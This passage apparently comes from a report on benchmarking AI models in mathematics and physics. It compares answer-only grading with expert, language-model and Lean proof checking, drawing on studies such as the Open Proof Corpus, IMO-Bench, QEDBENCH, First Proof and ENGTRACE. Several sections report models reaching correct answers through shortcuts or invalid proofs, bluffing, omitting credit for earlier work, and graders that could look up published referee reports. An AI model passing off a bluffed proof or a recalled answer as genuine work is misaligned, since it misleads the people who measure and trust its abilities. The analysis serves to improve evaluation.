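Unsolved problems protect better against lookup, since there is no answer to leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page about open problems describes a collection whose organizers chose questions for which a fairly simple program can check a proposed solution. A model may find a solution by search, but that would be a real discovery rather than a shortcut, provided the program checks everything that matters.

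In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures from a list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All 68 were open in August 2026, and the budget was $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%).

Even this protection lasts only until a solution is published. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. At the end of October 2026, every model it had tested had a published training cutoff earlier than the first of these solutions, but the training data of later models may include them. Such a model could succeed by recalling a solution, but not by guessing, because settling a conjecture requires a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

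## Grading the derivation as well as the answer

An open conjecture has no answer to match, so only a proof earns credit. But most scientific benchmarks ask for an answer, and many of them, including *TheoPhysEval*, check nothing else. Finding out how a model reached its answer requires reading the solution. Experts, language models and proof-checking programs can all do this, but they differ greatly in cost and in how many bad arguments they accept.

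### One set of solutions, two scores

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025) measured how often models reach the right answer with an invalid proof. Expert judges checked the proofs in solutions that had correctly answered 112 competition problems from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy when only the answer counted. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%.

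The paper also reports that 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. If that is a share of all the problems, about a third of o3's right answers had an invalid proof, and if it is a share of the right answers, about 40% did. In either case, grading the answers alone would not have shown the difference between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These losses include honest attempts that contain a gap, so they don't measure the share of credited answers that came from shortcuts. The method may also exaggerate the losses, because when a model got an answer wrong, Dekoninck and colleagues could generate new solutions until one was right. This favors lucky attempts on problems that the model usually fails.

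The three models are now old, but a gap also appears in work from 2026. In the audit by Ren and colleagues, shortcuts accounted for about a fifth of three leading models' accuracy in mathematics. Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, found a looser version of the gap in physics research. They gave seven models 50 tasks based on published studies and let them run their own calculations. Each attempt received a score out of 10, from 20 half-point criteria such as whether the setup was correct, and a level from 0 to 4 for how fully the evidence supported the conclusion.

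Of the 229 attempts that scored at least 8 out of 10, 83 (36%) fell short of the top level. Some of these had a well-supported main conclusion and lacked only a check on its validity or scope. Still, work can earn most of the points on a list of criteria without fully establishing its conclusion. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 6.3, but reached the top level in only 33% of its attempts.

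### Answers and proofs on different problems

IMO-Bench tests answers and proofs separately. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports scores on the benchmark's 400 short-answer problems and on 60 other problems that require a full proof, 30 basic and 30 advanced. Human experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7.

| Model (2025) | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
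| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

The columns cover different problems, so GPT-5's drop from 66% on short answers to 20% on proofs mixes the demand for a proof with a change in difficulty. It doesn't show that GPT-5 could prove less than a third of what it could answer. Gemini Deep Think, in the top row, scored higher on basic proofs than on short answers, and having to write a proof can't plausibly have made it more accurate.

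Comparisons within a column are safer because every model faced the same problems. DeepSeek R1 and o3 almost tied on short answers, yet o3 scored nearly twice as high on basic proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports a larger gap. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87% and 92% on the answers to a standard set of competition problems, but they scored 35%, 49% and 94% respectively on one set of simple logic proofs. Models with similar answer scores can therefore differ widely in their ability to write proofs.

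Models can also rank differently from one study to the next. On IMO-Bench, o3 wrote much better proofs than o4-mini, but in the Open Proof Corpus, o3 had the larger gap between answers and proofs. Reasoning effort doesn't explain the reversal, because o4-mini compared worse with o3 on IMO-Bench, where it ran at high effort, than in the Open Proof Corpus, where it ran at default settings.

None of this establishes that the gap between answers and derivations grows with difficulty. IMO-Bench scores fall steeply from basic to advanced proofs, but those problems have no separate answer scores. The best evidence that the gap grows still comes from *ProcessBench* and the three-tier audit of scientific solutions, which both compare problem sets from different sources. No study in which experts graded complete proofs appears to have measured the gap at several difficulty levels within one source.

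### What expert grading costs

Grading proofs takes time. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used 48 graders with doctoral-level training, who spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,360 university-level proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof.

School competition proofs are quicker to grade. Thirteen judges, all of them former olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection, graded the 5,062 proofs in the Open Proof Corpus within four weeks. They marked each proof only as correct or incorrect, and for most of the project they also saw a list of possible problems written by o4-mini. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them.

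Experts agree less often when they award points. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts grade 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

### First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. A model can't look up the solution, and usually there is no short answer to guess. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first ten problems in February, with the solutions encrypted until the deadline and no formal grading scheme. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved about eight of the ten problems, but says they also produced "thousands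 and thousands of pages of garbage".

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organizers had referees grade the solutions blind on a scale borrowed from journals: essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected (Harvard CMSA, *First Proof, Second Batch*, 2026). Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) published the referees' reports along with the solutions in *First Proof Second Batch*. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level problems absent from training data with formal grading by mathematicians. The best of the four systems got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

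Human referees can also give credit for an unexpected argument. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) notes that on three of the second-batch problems, a system's argument differed from the known solution. The referees also found that several solutions failed to credit earlier work, a fault that no answer key could reveal and that would be serious enough to count as plagiarism if a person had submitted them.

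The third batch, released in October 2026, added a penalty for bluffing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank or an openly partial result scored zero for correctness. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof scoring 0.5 or above counted as correct, which allowed for small, easily fixed errors.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports results for five systems. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems, so three of its five submissions were correct. With ten problems per batch, a single proof changes a score by ten percentage points. The problems and the scoring rule also changed between batches, so a rise from seven to nine doesn't measure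 progress.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* also tests its own system on the same problems, but without referees. A language model compared the system's results with the published answers, and the paper says these comparisons are not proof reviews. Without experts, even a benchmark of proofs can end up with a form of answer-only grading.

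### Language models as graders

In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 graded 292 proofs for about $118, or 40 cents each, and its verdicts matched the human labels 89.3% of the time. A majority vote over five attempts raised this to 90.8%, about the rate at which two human judges agree. Weaker models were much less accurate. GPT-4.1 was right 61% of the time, less than if it had rejected every proof, since 64% were incorrect. Three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than other models' proofs.

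Model graders did worse on university-level proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best of the seven model graders, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The reported rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro still matched the experts on about 82% of all verdicts, but that figure makes it look more dependable than it is.

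A lenient grader can raise a score just as a lucky guess can. In the formula for answer-only grading, g was the chance that a shortcut produces the accepted answer. When a model grades proofs, g is replaced by the chance that the grader passes a flawed proof, which affects the score more as sound proofs become rarer. The first row below follows from the reported rates, and the other two assume that the graders' error rates stay the same on harder problems.

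| Share of proofs that are sound | GPT-5.2 Pro: passed | Of those, flawed | Llama 4 Maverick: passed | Of those, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.7% | 74% | 17% | 90% | 27% |
| 30% | 54% | 49% | 82% | 64% |
| 10% | 43% | 79% | 77% | 87% |

If only 30% of the proofs on a benchmark were sound, nearly half of those that GPT-5.2 Pro passed as a grader would be flawed. If the benchmark instead checked for a matching whole number from 0 to 999, blind guesses would make up only about 0.2% of credited answers at the same level of ability. So when an answer is hard to guess, a designer should keep checking it and add the model's grade of the proof as a second check.

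The two checks work better together. In the earlier example with p = 0.3 and g = 0.2, also requiring GPT-5.2 Pro's approval would cut the share of credited answers reached by shortcuts from 31.8% to about 16%. This assumes that the grader is no more likely to approve shortcuts than other flawed proofs. That is optimistic, because a shortcut that ends in the right answer may look more convincing.

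Leniency also varied by subject and was worst in combinatorics, where guessing is easiest. Llama 4 Maverick gave scores there that were 0.36 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, some graders were harsher than the experts because they penalized steps that a specialist would take for granted. A stricter rubric did not bring GPT-5.2 Pro's scores closer to the experts', since the correlation was 0.69 under the general rubric and 0.67 under one that penalized using advanced theorems without proof.

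Ospanov and colleagues found similar limits in October 2026. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and planted errors worth a known number of points. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily. The two experts reached 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, the study's threshold for acceptable automatic scoring. Without these aids, the best model reached 0.53. The test has 48 solutions, and planted errors may be harder to spot than models' own mistakes.

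These results are compatible with the better ones from the Open Proof Corpus, because judging a school competition proof right or wrong is easier than grading a proof from 0 to 7 or judging graduate mathematics. GPT-5's accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus implies that it passed at most 17% of the flawed proofs, less than half the rate at which GPT-5.2 Pro passed flawed university-level proofs. A grader's reliability therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of proof.

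Averages hide many of these mistakes. On IMO-Bench, the automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated at 0.93 or higher with the experts' averages. But when models sorted individual proofs into four categories of roughly equal size without a reference solution, the best was right only 54% of the time. Such a grader may rank models well but still be unreliable for deciding whether a particular solution deserves credit. By contrast, the program that checked short answers matched human judgments on 98.9% of them.

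Graders can also take shortcuts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests model graders on proofs from First Proof and lets them search the web. Because the referees' reports are online, it blocks the First Proof website and checks which pages the graders visited.

### Checking intermediate values

In calculation problems, a program can check much of the derivation. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 templates for engineering problems. Each template is a short program that picks realistic numbers, writes the question, and computes the answer along with every intermediate quantity in a reference solution. These intermediate quantities are the milestones. In a problem that asks for the volume of a chemical reactor, for example, the reaction rate might be a milestone.

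The evaluator searches a model's solution for each milestone and accepts a value within 0.5% of the correct one. A language model given the correct values reviews only the milestones that the search misses, which are 11% to 24% of the total. Most of the effort went into the templates, which experts wrote and three specialists had to approve over six rounds of review. Once approved, a template can generate any number of problems with new values.

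The current version tests 11 models, most of them from 2026. The best five had similar final-answer scores, between 0.94 and 0.98 even on the hardest level, and similar milestone coverage, at about 0.89 to 0.92 overall. A check of the written arithmetic found a clearer difference, flagging at least one calculation in 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's right answers and 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Claude Sonnet 5 showed only about 1.6 times as many calculations, which can't explain the gap. However, a flag may concern a single badly rounded digit, so it is weak evidence of a shortcut.

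Milestones are more informative about wrong answers than right ones. Among the four lowest-scoring models, wrong solutions still contained 46% to 59% of the milestones, but answer-only grading treats them the same as blind guesses. The experts who read 137 wrong answers attributed most of them to calculation slips and found that conceptual errors were rarer on easy problems. Because they looked only at wrong answers, this can't show whether bad reasoning behind right answers becomes more common as problems get harder.

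A test of derivation that matches numbers penalizes a solver who takes a valid route around a milestone, but not one who misstates the physics and still writes the right numbers. Gull and colleagues planted 60 wrongly stated rules in solutions with correct answers. The automatic checks flagged none of them, and four model judges each caught at most about a third. In real solutions with correct answers, the arithmetic check and a model judge together found only 36% of the faulty steps that experts had marked. Ren and colleagues' test showed that step checkers have trouble with shortcuts too.

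Rubrics allow more freedom, since a grader can give credit for a correct setup or a justified approximation by any route, but scores again depend on the grader's judgment. In the physics research tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol applied the rubric. Experts agreed with it on 82% of the criteria they reviewed, but on only 76% of those that determined whether the conclusion was fully supported. GPT-5.6-Sol was also one of the seven models under test, so an outside grader would have been better.

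### What a Lean check guarantees

With a formal proof, graders don't have to judge whether an argument is convincing. The solver writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel rejects a proof that has a gap or relies on an unproved guess. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

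The kernel does not check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Take the problem about the longest round trip through 1,038 points on a circle, where the guessed formula gives 537,686. A full solution must prove that some trip has this length and that no trip is longer. The second part is the hard one, and a careless formal statement could leave it out. The kernel would then accept a proof of the first part alone. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that for ten results from OpenAI, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

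The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how to grade a derivation that is too long for a person to read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The statement it proves is short, and people had written it beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that the checkers confirmed that Alpöge had proved this version and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) quotes the Lean and Mathlib communities certifying both the statement and the proof.

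A benchmark can copy this arrangement by having experts write and check the formal statements before any model sees them. This makes more work for the organizers, who must formalize each problem, and a harder task for the models, which must write in Lean. In 2025 the Lean requirement was a severe handicap. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a set of university competition problems, while the best openly available Lean model solved less than 19% of the full collection. The Riemann proof suggests that this handicap has shrunk a great deal since then.

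Formal proof can check only part of a scientific derivation. Lean could check that a hanging elastic rope forms a parabola, given equations for the forces on it, but a person or another kind of test has to check whether those equations describe the rope. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* avoids this difficulty by using abstract logic problems in a very simple notation, which makes checking easy but moves the test further from science.

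### Derivations written after the answer

All these methods grade what the model submits, but a model may recall the answer or guess a formula from small cases, then write a derivation that leads to it. Even a careful grader could then learn little from the written solution about how the model reached its answer.

Guessing the answer first need not matter in a test of whether the model can establish it. Someone who notices that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 are all squares may guess that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The proof takes one more line, since the next odd number is 2n + 1 and adding it to n² gives (n + 1)². This proof does not rely on the guess. Mathematicians often work this way, and Ren and colleagues' definition allows it, since the criterion is whether the solution independently establishes the answer.

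A model given the correct answer can still fail to write a valid proof. Dekoninck and colleagues added the final answer, where one existed, to the university competition problems in the Open Proof Corpus. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not produce a valid proof for about 17% of these problems.

The objection is stronger when a problem is meant to test discovery. Proving the formula for the odd numbers is easier than finding it, and a model that remembers the formula doesn't have to find it. A valid proof still deserves credit for establishing the result, but it is weak evidence that the model could have discovered it. Unpublished problems help because they make recall less likely.

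The reply also depends on the derivation being valid, so the grader's reliability matters again. The two lines of justification that a model added to its recalled parabola did not establish the shape of the elastic rope. A careful expert can see that, but a grader that passes 38% of flawed proofs may well accept the justification.
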